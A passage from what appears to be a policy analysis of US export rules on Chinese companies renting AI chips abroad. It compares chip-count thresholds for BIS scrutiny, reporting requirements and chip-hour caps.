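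Reports to BIS would help with tenants that split their work among operators, because the agency could combine what each operator sees. The rule already requires monthly reports on chips that go to American companies in the five listed countries (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS could ask every operator with Chinese tenants for similar reports. Reporting alone would keep Chinese engineers on CUDA and tell Washington more about their work, but it wouldn't slow them down.

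#### Where to set the limit

Tan also proposes that BIS scrutinize only applications for clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. That size is hard to determine. The table compares three possible limits with the leases whose sizes are public.

| Limit | Basis | Known leases above it |
|---|---|---|
| About 333 B200s | The November rule | All of them |
| About 2,000 B200s | The low end of DePue's best estimate for training V4-Pro | All of them |
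| About 230,000 B200s | Tan's view that INF Tech's cluster was "orders of magnitude" too small | Only Oracle's in Johor, if estimates of its size are right |

Raising the limit from 333 chips to 2,000 would make no difference to the big leases, but it would spare startups and operators with many small customers. Moonshot's scrapped Indonesian deal would probably have been below the 2,000-chip limit. The highest limit would let almost every known lease continue. DeepSeek probably trained V4-Pro with about a hundredth as many chips as that limit allows, which is good evidence that it is too high.

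No limit on the number of chips fully prevents training, since a tenant can use a small cluster for longer. By DePue's estimates, the work that went into V4-Pro would take one to almost two years on 333 B200s. A model that took that long would be out of date when it was finished, so the limit mostly works. A cap on total chip-hours would stop such runs without blocking a company from renting 1,000 chips for a weekend.

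Small clusters are much more useful for inference than for training. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may now train their models in China and run them abroad. This would reverse what Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly do today. It would also mean using Huawei's chips for training, where they perform worst.
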